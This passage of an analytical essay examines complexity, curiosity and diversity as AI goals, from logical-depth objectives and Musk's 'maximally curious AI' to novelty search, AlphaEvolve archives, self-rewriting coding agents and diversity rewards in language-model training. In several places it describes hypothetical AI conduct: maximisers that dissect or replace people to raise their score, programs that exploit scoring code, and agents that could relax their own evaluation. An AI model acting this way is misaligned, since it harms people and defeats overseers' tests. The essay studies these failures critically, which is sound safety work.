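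The theory also seems to make some people worth more than others. Vidal and Delahaye acknowledge that, at first sight, applying it strictly would value a genius above an average person. They reply that denying equality would cause serious social and political difficulties, and that equal rights fit best with democracy and therefore with social efficiency. That reasoning applies to humans, who have to live together, but not to an AI that doesn't depend on a functioning human society. They also value happiness indirectly, because it helps people survive and build things, so the theory gives little reason to object to suffering that leaves a person's complexity intact.

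Even without these problems, depth is too easy to produce. Vidal and Delahaye themselves give the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that takes vast computation to maintain, as an example of great logical depth. An AI that maximised depth could fill the universe with such long computations, which need no readers, listeners or living things.

### Depth relative to humanity

*Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to avoid this by tying depth to humanity. Its author worried that an AI that maximised plain depth would chop people up to make better computers. Let $u$ describe the universe at some future time and $h$ describe humanity today. $D(u)$ is the logical depth of $u$, and $D(u/h)$ is its depth relative to $h$, meaning roughly the computing time needed to produce $u$ if one already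 has $h$. The first proposal was to maximise

$$f(u) = \frac{D(u/h)}{D(u)}.$$

The author hoped that this would favour futures that build on what humanity has already worked out. One commenter described terrible futures that might still score well, such as one where the AI overwrites human brains with a program for solving logic puzzles, or uses people as parts of a giant computer. The author replied that these futures would also have a high $D(u)$, which lowers the score, but realised while explaining this that the formula was wrong. The next version was $(D(h)+D(u/h))/D(u)$.

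The same commenter then imagined a spy who encrypts a deep message with a random key. The result looks like shallow noise to everyone except those who have the key. An AI could similarly hide long computations in patterns that are deep only relative to $h$. The author concluded that the formula was still wrong and gave up on ratios. *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* proposes a difference instead, the computing time that one saves by already having $h$:

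$$g(u) = D(u) - D(u/h).$$

An example with invented numbers shows why the ratios failed. Suppose $h$ has a depth of 100 and computing times add up when one process continues from another.

| Future | $D(u)$ | $D(u/h)$ | First formula | Second formula | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human history continues | 300 | 200 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Alien machinery replaces humanity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0 |
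| Almost everything is rubble | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 101 | 0 |
| Alien machinery replaces humanity but stores a record of it | 1,100 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 100 |

The first formula scores alien machinery above human history, because $h$ doesn't help compute something unrelated to humanity. The second gives rubble by far the highest score, because it divides by depth and rubble has almost none. The difference ranks human history above both, as the author wanted, but it can't distinguish human history from a stored record. In the earlier discussion, the author gave a rough rule that $D(u/h)$ is greater than $D(u)-D(h)$, which implies that the difference can never exceed $D(h)$, however long human history continues. A complete record of humanity in a vault already reaches that limit, even if nobody is alive.

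A commenter on the second post found another unwelcome solution. The AI could run a scrambling procedure on $h$ repeatedly, for as long as possible, and fill the universe with the output. This output is much easier to compute with $h$ than without it, but it contains nothing that people care about. The author wasn't convinced, because scrambled output may count as random and therefore shallow. This objection works for short outputs, but if the output is longer than the shortest description of $h$, the quickest plausible way to produce it still uses $h$.

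The second post also includes a version that averages over many ways of computing $u$, weighted towards the simpler ones. The author intends this to give some credit to processes such as moral reflection, even if they aren't the fastest route to a given future, but expects it to favour them only marginally.

The objection that seems most damaging concerns $h$. The author would include human DNA, brains, culture and technology in the description, so that it contains everything that might matter and nobody has to identify what is essential. A commenter asked why not, in that case, simply instruct the machine not to let $h$ cease to exist. That instruction would need the same description but leave out the logical depth.

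### A maximally curious AI

Elon Musk proposed a version of this goal without a formula. When he launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he said that it would try to "understand the universe" (McBride and Metz, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*, 2023). *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes Musk's argument that a maximally curious AI would be on humanity's side because a universe with humanity is much more interesting than one without it, just as Earth is much more interesting than Mars. Musk preferred this to programming morality into an AI, partly because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

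Musk has kept to this view. *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity*, from The News International, describes a video in which he says that "maximally curious AI is the safest AI". On the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026, he argued that nobody can understand the universe without existing, so an AI with the mission of understanding it would try to spread intelligence and would also want to see how humanity develops. He called these outcomes probabilities, not certainties, and said that he didn't expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than they are.

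In February 2026, Fortune reported that Musk's rocket company SpaceX was buying xAI. According to Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială*, he later told the staff of Cursor, a newly acquired coding company, that humanity won't be able to control AI, so SpaceXAI should be the first to build technology that handles this control automatically. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could make no sense of this reason for building powerful AI before others do. It makes some sense if Musk believes that his company's AI would have the right values and its rivals' wouldn't, but then the argument depends on whether curiosity is the right value.

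The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked Musk whether humans are really the most interesting collection of atoms, and Musk answered that they are more interesting than rocks. Patel said that the AI could turn people into something more interesting. Musk replied with the best argument for his position, that eliminating humanity would free only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of identical robots, and would destroy all the information about how humanity might develop.

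The comparison is convincing only if the robots are identical. As Patel pointed out, the AI could make a million different kinds of robot. It could also record or simulate people and use Earth for something else. Keeping humanity would take few resources, but a maximiser accepts even a small improvement, so Musk needs to show that no other use of Earth would interest the AI more.

Patel also observed that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees, but created protected areas for them instead. Musk's example is a real case of a more intelligent species sparing a less intelligent one, but humans have reasons to protect chimpanzees other than curiosity, and a purely curious AI would not have those reasons.

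Alexander objects that an AI could find humans interesting and still harm them. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their experiments usually harm the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or dissect a few thousand people and then study crude simulations of people instead. After a thousand years of watching people flourish, it might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's result suggests a similar problem. If an AI chose what to study by expected compression progress, a long period without discoveries about humans would give it a strong reason to study something else.

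The AI might also be interested in different things from us. Alexander imagines that fingerprints turn out to be the most complex thing about people, so the AI grows a trillion fingers in vats. If the AI used a mathematical definition of complexity, it might prefer random noise to people. Compression progress was designed to exclude noise, but it has an equivalent problem, as the seed device shows.

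His other objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI maximally curious. Developers can reward behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. An AI that explores jungles and the moons of Neptune might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might empty the solar system so that nothing was left to be uncertain about. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because new people would make those things harder to understand.

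Alexander invented these possibilities, and Musk hasn't defined "interesting" precisely enough to rank them against humanity, so nobody can prove which a curious AI would choose. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, adds the more practical worry that the former safety team has left xAI. Musk responded that safety teams exist only to reassure outsiders and that safety is everyone's job.

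### Preserving kinds of things, or information about them

A goal of maximum diversity might protect the human species more directly, since wiping out any species leaves one fewer kind of thing, but it would not protect individual people. Vidal and Delahaye mention Noah's ark, where a single pair of each species was enough. If the AI merely counted kinds, a few hundred humans in a reserve would be worth as much as eight billion. A measure that also rewards balance, such as an effective number, could be worse. It is highest when all kinds are equally common, so if humans made up more than an equal share, the AI could raise its score by reducing their numbers.

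Another argument is that an AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to keep complex things, even if it doesn't value complexity or diversity for its own sake. Complex things take a long time to develop and may turn out to be useful. Vidal and Delahaye give the examples of non-Euclidean geometry, which had no practical use until physicists needed it for relativity, and number theory, which had none until it became the basis of modern cryptography. An AI that destroyed humanity early on might lose something it would later need and couldn't rebuild.

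This is a real reason for caution, but it protects humanity only while the AI expects people to be more useful than anything else it could do with their land and energy. It is also mainly a reason to preserve information, and the AI could keep most of what it might need later by storing human DNA, brain scans and libraries on a small part of the planet. The reason also weakens as the AI learns more about people, much as Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser explores only while exploring is still useful.

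### Better than rocks

Each of these arguments compares a world with people in it to something much duller, such as Mars, a heap of rubble or a galaxy of identical robots, and the world with people scores higher. But a maximiser looks for whatever scores highest among everything it could bring about, and none of the arguments show that this includes people.

Arbital explains how designers come to choose a hackable goal. They consider some plans, see that the highest-scoring one is also good by their own values, and expect the AI to follow it. But the AI can choose from a larger set, and a plan the designers never considered may score higher and be terrible by their values. Schmidhuber considered doing science and art, and overlooked building devices that reveal their keys. A commenter on the first depth proposal argued that, to preserve humanity, a goal must rank human survival above every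 alternative a powerful and creative AI might devise. The author conceded that the futures we would like best probably score high on the formula without scoring highest.

People may make this mistake because they look for good ways to achieve a goal. Someone who wonders how an AI would produce smiles thinks of making people happy, and is unlikely to think of covering the planet with microscopic smiley faces. *Missing the weird alternative* offers this psychological explanation, but sensibly tells readers to decide first whether the oversight is dangerous.

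The objection is stronger against some proposals than others. It is close to conclusive against compression progress, because the seed device is a specific plan that clearly scores higher than science. It is slightly weaker against the difference formula for depth, under which a record of humanity only ties with living people, though a tie wouldn't protect them. Against Musk, it shows only that his argument is incomplete. Even so, people are one arrangement of matter among an enormous number, so a simple criterion that doesn't mention them is very unlikely to rank them first. Arbital likens such a ranking to a 1,000-byte program reproducing the text of *Hamlet*.

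### Can defenders repair the goal?

Defenders could set a minimum instead of asking for as much complexity as possible. If the goal were 900,000 bits of compression progress a day, one seed device would satisfy it, and the AI would have no reason to turn the planet into more of them. But there would also be no reason to expect the goal to lead to anything good, since the AI could reach the minimum without people. Arbital describes milder optimisation as inadequate on its own for this kind of reason. And if the AI tried to maximise its certainty of never falling below the minimum, it would still have reason to keep adding spare devices and defences without limit.

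Another repair is to add a clause that protects humans. MIRI illustrates the difficulty with an AI that maximises smiles. Its programmers forbid it to give people drugs, so it looks for ways to make their brains produce opiates instead. Similarly, a rule against killing people would permit an AI to keep them unconscious in storage, and a rule against that would still permit the next most similar option. If someone did find wording that worked, the clause rather than the complexity goal would keep people safe. The AI could then pursue complexity in the rest of the universe, which might be a good arrangement, but the designers would still have had to specify what matters about human lives.

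Another defence of the depth proposals, from their author, is that depth is so hard to compute that an AI trying to maximise it would get bogged down. A commenter answered that this is true of any goal that is hard to compute, so it isn't a point in favour of depth. In practice, developers would have to use an approximation, and the AI would then optimise for the approximation's errors as well. An AI also doesn't need to calculate depth to increase it, since scrambling a file for long enough would probably work.

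Alexander would rather not give an AI a final goal of this kind yet. If people first build an AI that follows orders, they can order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. They couldn't do this with an AI whose final goal was curiosity. Musk thinks nobody will be able to give orders to a vastly more intelligent system for long. If he is right, nobody will be able to correct a badly chosen goal either, and the designers would need far better evidence that people would survive the AI's pursuit of that goal than the fact that people are more interesting than rocks.

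## Novelty as a guide for search

Diversity is a risky final goal, but it can work well as a guide in the search for something else. Engineers looking for a robot controller or a faster program usually score each candidate by how close it comes to the goal, keep the best ones and vary them. This method fails when the route to the goal leads through candidates that score badly. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare such problems to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder as the wearer pulls. The wearer gets free by first pushing the fingers together, a move that a search rewarding visible progress would reject. They call a problem deceptive if its scores mislead the search in this way.

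Nobody knows in advance which intermediate steps a goal requires, so Lehman and Stanley propose rewarding a candidate only for behaving differently from earlier candidates. Novelty then serves as a proxy for being a useful step towards the goal.

### Novelty search

Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm that is unusual only in how it scores candidates. It keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and makes altered copies of the ones with the highest scores.

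The designer starts by choosing a behaviour description, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the position where it ended up. The algorithm compares this description with those of the current population and of an archive, which holds past candidates that were very novel when they appeared. The novelty of candidate $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$:

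$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

If the score is above a set threshold, $x$ joins the archive.

For example, suppose $k$ is 2 and earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres scores 0.5, and one that reaches 7 metres scores 4.5. After a few more robots have stopped near 7 metres, stopping there scores almost nothing. The archive prevents the search from leaving a place and later getting the same reward for returning. Using only the nearest neighbours avoids the main flaw of mean pairwise distance, which favours clusters at the extremes. A robot in a crowded corner gets a low score, however far away the other corners are.

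Lehman and Stanley use a two-legged robot to explain why searching for novelty can produce useful behaviour. At first, the robot can do something new by falling over in a different way. Once it has run out of new ways to fall, it has to stay upright for a while to do something new. Their algorithm also starts with very small neural networks and gradually adds parts, so it tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones.

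### The deceptive maze

In the main experiment, a simulated robot moved through a maze using sensors that detected nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The maze had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot could score well on distance by driving into one and staying there. Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm with three kinds of score: closeness to the goal, novelty, and a random number.

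In the easier of two mazes, rewarding closeness to the goal and rewarding novelty each produced a successful robot in all 40 runs, but rewarding novelty took about a third as many trials. In the harder maze, novelty succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and closeness in 3, which was no better than the 4 successes from random scores that ignored the robots' behaviour.

Novelty search still succeeds less often in harder mazes. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) later reported 48 successful runs of novelty search in the same hard maze, but 39 and 24 in two harder ones.

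### MAP-Elites

Novelty search produces many kinds of behaviour but does not optimise any of them. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, an algorithm that does both. Suppose an engineer wants fast robots of different sizes. The engineer chooses height and weight as the two axes of a grid and divides each into ranges. The algorithm tests some random designs and puts each in the cell for its height and weight. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, alters a copy of the design in it, tests the result, and places the new design in the cell for its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. The engineer ends up with the fastest robot found for each combination of height and weight the search reached.

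Tall robots don't compete with short ones, so nobody has to decide how much speed to trade for diversity. Mouret and Clune describe a case where that decision would have been difficult. Researchers evolving soft robots found that the designs rarely used a stiff, bone-like material. Rewarding the use of bone might have produced robots with far too much of it, and no one knew the right amount beforehand. When the amount of bone is one axis of the grid, the search looks for the best robot for each amount.

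Their first experiment evolved neural networks to recognise patterns in both halves of an eight-pixel image. The grid's axes were a network's connection cost and how clearly it divided into modules. In 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid, and with better networks, than ordinary evolution, random sampling and a version of novelty search. It also found better networks overall, even though ordinary evolution selected only for performance. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of four good networks, the lineages often crossed distant parts of the grid, which suggests that keeping other types of network helped. They describe all these results as preliminary.

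Overcoming deception may not require an explicit reward for diversity. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) split the reward in the same kind of maze into many separate rewards, one for each region. It then used lexicase selection, which chooses parents by comparing candidates on one reward at a time, in random order. With 16 or 64 rewards, this beat MAP-Elites. But the split still relied on someone knowing that the robot's position mattered.

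### Which behaviours count as different

Novelty search succeeded in the hard maze partly because the maze was enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, a robot could always earn novelty by driving to another spot in the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. The usual method of rewarding closeness to the goal also rarely succeeded, solving it in 2 of 100.

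A more detailed behaviour description makes more behaviours count as new, but it did not cause the same trouble in the enclosed hard maze. Novelty search solved the maze about as quickly when Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position at 200 moments (400 numbers) instead of only at the end. They attribute this to the algorithm trying simple networks first, since pointless meandering usually takes a complicated one. However, Mouret and Clune report that novelty search works poorly with very large behaviour spaces, so this result may not carry over to other problems.

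Leaving out information that matters does more harm. When the description recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, two robots in different parts of the maze could count as identical, and novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. Recording positions on a coarse grid did much less harm, because it still distinguished robots that were far apart.

The designer therefore decides before the search begins which differences will count. The final position was a good description because the designers already knew that the task was to reach a location. MAP-Elites doesn't protect differences that aren't on one of its axes. If the grid records only height and weight, a slow robot with a promising new kind of leg loses its place to any faster robot of the same height and weight.

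### The noisy television

Curious agents in reinforcement learning learn to predict what they will observe next and get a reward when the prediction is wrong, so they don't need a behaviour description. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone. In about 75% of 48 Atari games, the agents with the best kind of input scored higher than an agent acting at random, although they never saw the score. The researchers suggest this is because game designers arrange their games so that exploring is usually rewarded.

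They also built a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last one. An agent trained on that reward alone never reached the last room. Agents also rewarded for surprise typically learned to reach it every time. Then the researchers added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. An agent can't learn to predict which channel will come up, so it could keep earning the surprise reward by changing channels. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal.

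A reward for surprise thus has the same defect as Kolmogorov complexity, because noise scores highest on both. One early remedy, in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), was to predict only what the agent controls or what can affect it. The agent would then no longer be rewarded for watching leaves move unpredictably. As *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out, this doesn't help when the agent holds a television's remote control, because the agent then controls the television.

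Another remedy is to reward learning instead of surprise, as Schmidhuber's compression progress does. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) compared several versions of this reward in a grid of 900 cells. In one half of the grid, each cell had a fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels, while in the other half, each cell showed a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured each agent's prediction error on the learnable half.

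| What the agent is rewarded for | Prediction error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Surprise | 7.11 |
| Visiting cells it has rarely visited | 5.59 |
| Drop in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Surprise above the estimated unlearnable part | 1.86 |

Guessing a value halfway between the two possibilities for every pixel would give an error of 7.07, so the agent that sought surprise had learned practically nothing useful. Rewarding the drop in error worked much better but still did worse than random movement, because the drop after one update is a noisy measure of progress. The best method trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain however long the agent practises, and rewards the agent only for error above that level. The second network learns quickly because it only has to predict how hard a cell is, not what the cell will show.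 Random movement is an unusually strong baseline in a grid without obstacles, and Bhaskara and Wang have yet to test their method in more complex environments.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) tested a related method in a 3D maze and in Atari games. The method also trains a second network to predict how wrong the previous version of the agent's model would have been, and it rewards the agent for the model's improvement since then. The agent explored more of the maze than agents trained with rival methods, and scored higher in the games.

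These remedies deal with noise, but like compression progress, they still reward an agent for learning useless patterns, for as long as it can find new ones.

### Archives of programs

Language models have made evolutionary search much more powerful because they can change a program in sensible ways, whereas older algorithms changed it at random. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the best-known system of this kind, a language model modifies some of the better programs in a population, and fixed code runs each new program and gives it a numerical score (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. According to Google DeepMind (2026), it has since helped to solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős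 and improved the known lower bounds for Ramsey numbers.

AlphaEvolve stores its programs in a database inspired by MAP-Elites and by "islands", but *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's developers have published few details. In OpenEvolve, the open-source version, each island is a separate population with its own grid, and the islands occasionally exchange their best programs. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) explains that OpenEvolve also shows the language model a few programs from the grid as inspiration, alongside the one it has to modify.

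The axes of these grids can be crude. *RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for better retrieval algorithms, has one axis for complexity, measured by the length of the code, and one for diversity, measured by the edit distance from the other programs. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Like word-overlap measures, these axes depend on a program's text rather than on how it works. Renaming every variable increases the edit distance without changing what the program does, and two algorithms that work in completely different ways can land in the same cell, where the search discards the one with the lower score.

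### What the archives contribute

Such a system can succeed for reasons other than its diversity. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tested this most directly by comparing MAP-Elites with a simple list of the best programs so far, where a new program replaces the worst one if it scores higher. The system surpassed AlphaEvolve's results only with MAP-Elites. Exchanging programs between islands also helped, but exchanging them too often made the islands more alike and worsened the results.

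Other evidence is less favourable. *AdaEvolve* (2026) tested a similar system on two problems by removing parts of it. The largest loss came from removing the written advice that a language model gives when the search is stuck, and changing how the islands worked mattered less. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that some earlier systems kept more diversity but found worse solutions, while others kept less and found better ones. So more diversity in the archive doesn't reliably improve the search, even when that is its only purpose.

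Archives also help coding agents that rewrite themselves. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one simple agent that could edit its own code, but not its underlying language model. Their system keeps every new version that can still edit code. When choosing which version to modify next, it favours those with high scores and few descendants, but any version has some chance. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. A system without an archive, which always modified its latest working version, did worse. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents, so a search that accepted only improvements would have missed that route.

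Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, extended the system so that agents can also rewrite the procedure by which they improve themselves. They ran it five times with an archive and five times without:

| Task | Starting agent | Median without archive | Median with archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.710 |
| Designing rewards for a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.116 | 0.372 |

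The differences are statistically significant, but they probably overstate what diversity contributes. The starting agent scored zero on the first task only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. More importantly, the system without an archive had to continue from its latest version even if the last change had damaged it, so it lacked both a way to undo mistakes and a varied collection to draw on. Comparing the archive with a system that always returned to its best version would separate these two effects. Newer systems score much higher without showing how much diversity contributes. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) raised an agent's score from 50.8% to 93.2% on 60 coding tasks, and removing either of two components lowered the score by between 13 and 19 percentage points, but neither removal isolated the effect of diversity.

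### Models that judge what is interesting

Edit distance and hand-drawn grids both miss much of what people mean by an interesting difference. The systems OMNI and OMNI-EPIC use a language model as a substitute for human judgement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes this approach as aiming at "human-aligned interestingness". A model trained on human writing could plausibly reject the noisy television and classify stacking eleven blocks instead of ten as hardly a new task, even if a formula places the two tasks far apart.

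This replaces a crude proxy with a better one, but a search that makes thousands of attempts will still find and keep some results that the judge wrongly approves. The judge also limits the search, because a good imitation of human judgment would rate a strange intermediate step as pointless if it looked pointless to people, and novelty search was designed to keep such steps.

### Tests that the search can't change

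Novelty search has no test for success, so in the maze a separate check was used to determine whether each robot had reached the goal. A successful run in the hard maze took about 35,000 trials on average, and nearly all of those robots were useless. That was acceptable because the trials were simulations that took little compute and the check was reliable. Someone who wanted varied behaviour for its own sake would have no reason to prefer the robot that reached the goal to one that got stuck in an unusual place.

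Systems such as AlphaEvolve use the external test as the search objective, so its flaws matter more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to generate about 2,500 designs for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Results on held-out data lagged behind the scores that the search was improving, and the researchers had to investigate why. The scores were also noisy, so the best of 2,500 was likely to be partly luck. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) adds a second agent to reject programs that exploit the scoring code. Without such a check, an archive could make cheating worse, because a program that cheats can keep its cell and pass the trick on to its descendants.

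Open-ended search, which produces new things without a fixed endpoint, makes testing harder still. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, Sheth and colleagues (2025) argue that open-ended systems carry risks that systems built for a fixed task don't. They call for oversight by people and machines, guidelines that change as the system does, and continuous safety testing. Supporters of open-ended search accept much of this, and *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) treats solving the safety problems as a minimum requirement for any system worth building.

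The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers describe how the problem could arise in their system. If the benchmark doesn't measure safety, changes that raise the score may make the agent less safe, and the effect may grow over later generations. The code could also become too complicated for people to check. They ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit and kept a complete record of which version came from which. They found no harmful behaviour. The agents also couldn't alter the procedure that chose which versions to modify. The main experiments in *Hyperagents* kept that procedure and the evaluation fixed too, although the researchers have begun to let agents improve the selection procedure. If an agent could rewrite its own evaluation, relaxing the test would often be easier than getting better at the task.

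No test of a story or a piece of advice is as reliable as checking whether a maze was solved, which is one reason developers who reward diversity in language models often also require a minimum level of quality. A system that pursued novelty as its final goal would have no outside test. It would also run its trials in the real world instead of a simulator, and discarding a failed trial wouldn't undo any harm it had caused.

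## Rewarding distance between answers in language model training

A chatbot's users see its answers directly, with no test to filter out useless ones, so a developer who wants varied answers has to reward both quality and difference. A common method is to sample several answers to the same prompt, measure how far apart they are, and add that distance to the reward.

### Why reward training narrows a model

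The best policy under a penalised reward multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If $\beta$ is 0.05 and one answer's reward is 0.3 higher than another's, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's becomes about 400 times what it was before training.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this policy gives every answer a nonzero probability, as long as the reference model did, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. But a nonzero probability can still be too small to matter. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when the task was to choose evenly among options, the models picked the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the gap in log-odds was over 14, which is more than a million to one in favour of the model's most likely option. Doubling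 the sampling temperature would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

Human raters make the problem worse, because they favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises a 2025 result by Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, who found that raters tend to prefer answers that a pretrained model considers likely, even among equally correct ones. This is typicality bias, and the formula above shows what it does. If the bias adds $b \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ to an answer's true quality $q(y)$, the best policy becomes

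$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+b/\beta}\, \exp(q(y)/\beta).$$

Suppose Tokyo, Budapest and Hanoi are equally good answers and start at 50%, 30% and 20%. Unbiased raters would leave those shares unchanged. If $b$ is four times $\beta$, the exponent is 5 and the shares become 92%, 7% and 1%. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, and neither would a more accurate reward model, since it would copy the raters' bias more faithfully.

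*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an experiment by Liu that traced the loss of diversity to training on preferences. Fine-tuning on example answers had preserved diversity, but direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced it. After DPO, all the model's answers meant the same thing for 40% to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test. However, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuning on examples can also make outputs too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

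Much of the variety seems to remain in the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, a way to recover some of it without training. For example, the user asks the model for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The training methods below are meant to make a model's answers varied without this extra step.

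### Entropy, rarity and similarity

The oldest remedy is to add the policy's entropy to the reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* includes an identity that shows why this is risky for text:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

The usual penalty for drifting from the reference model therefore already includes an entropy bonus, as well as a reward for text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Adding a separate entropy bonus strengthens the first without strengthening the second. Since nearly all word sequences are gibberish, a large enough bonus makes the model tend towards gibberish.

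*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), or DivPO, changes the pairs of answers that a model learns from in direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers normally sample a group of answers and pair the highest-reward answer with a worse one. DivPO sets a reward threshold, then pairs the most unusual answer above it with the most ordinary answer below it. If a model asked for a city names Tokyo six times and Hanoi once, and all seven answers are above the threshold, Hanoi becomes the preferred example. The aim is to make all good answers about equally probable.

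DivPO has had mixed results. *Forty Shades of Blue* tested it as a rival method on Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The mean embedding distance between answers to open-ended questions rose from 0.132 to 0.274, and average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 66.2%. When the model reasoned before answering, the distance rose only from 0.136 to 0.200, and accuracy fell from 75.8% to 71.7%.

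A third approach lowers the reward of answers that resemble the rest of the group. *DRA-GRPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides each answer's reward by one plus the sum of its embedding similarities to the others. In a group of six, a correct answer with a similarity of 0.9 to each of the others keeps 18% of its reward, and one with a similarity of 0.2 keeps half. A reward of zero stays at zero, however unusual the answer. On five mathematics benchmarks, the method raised a small model's average accuracy from 54.8% to 56.7% with one standard training algorithm and from 56.0% to 58.2% with another. About 70% of the second gain came from solving three more problems on two short exams, so it could easily be luck.

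### The determinant as a reward

Chen and colleagues, who ran the travel experiment, wanted a reward for the whole group of answers. Their method, DQO (diversity quality optimization), samples $k$ answers to a prompt, usually four, embeds them with a small model, and measures their diversity by the determinant of their similarity table $L$. The group's reward is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(y_i) + \alpha \log\det L,$$

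minus the usual penalty for drift, with $\alpha$ setting the weight on diversity.

If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the ideal probability of a group of answers is proportional to

$$\det L\,\prod_{i=1}^{k} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i)\exp(r(y_i)/\beta).$$

Each answer is like an arrow whose direction depends on its meaning and whose length grows with its reward. The ideal policy favours groups of long arrows that point in different directions. A real model can only approximate this because it writes each answer independently. If two cities are equally good and completely different answers, the ideal pair always contains both, but a model that names each half the time will name the same city twice in half of its pairs.

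An exact duplicate makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity, so Chen and colleagues add 1 to every diagonal entry of the table. For a group of four answers, the diversity score then runs from 1.61 when all are identical to 2.77 when they are wholly different. The researchers credit each answer with the amount the score would drop without it, which is 0.22 for a fourth copy of the same answer and 0.69 for an answer unlike the other three. Quality rewards are on a similar scale, so diversity rarely outweighs a large difference in quality.

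Lowering the added constant from 1 to 0.1 makes the gap between identical and wholly different groups about five times as large. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, the share of distinct four-word runs then rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the quality score dropped from 6.56 to 3.44.

In the travel experiment, Chen and colleagues compared the determinant with mean pairwise distance. The last column gives the effective number of cities at order 1:

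| Diversity reward | Cities named in 100 answers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
| Mean pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 3.0 |
| Determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 4.6 |

With the pairwise distance reward, the model's answers were concentrated on two cities, as expected from a measure that gives high scores to clusters at the extremes. The determinant reward produced nearly three times as many cities, but seven of the eleven appeared only once, so the effective number of cities was only about 50% higher. Tokyo almost disappeared under both diversity rewards, so training seems to have replaced the model's most common answer with new common answers rather than adding alternatives to it.

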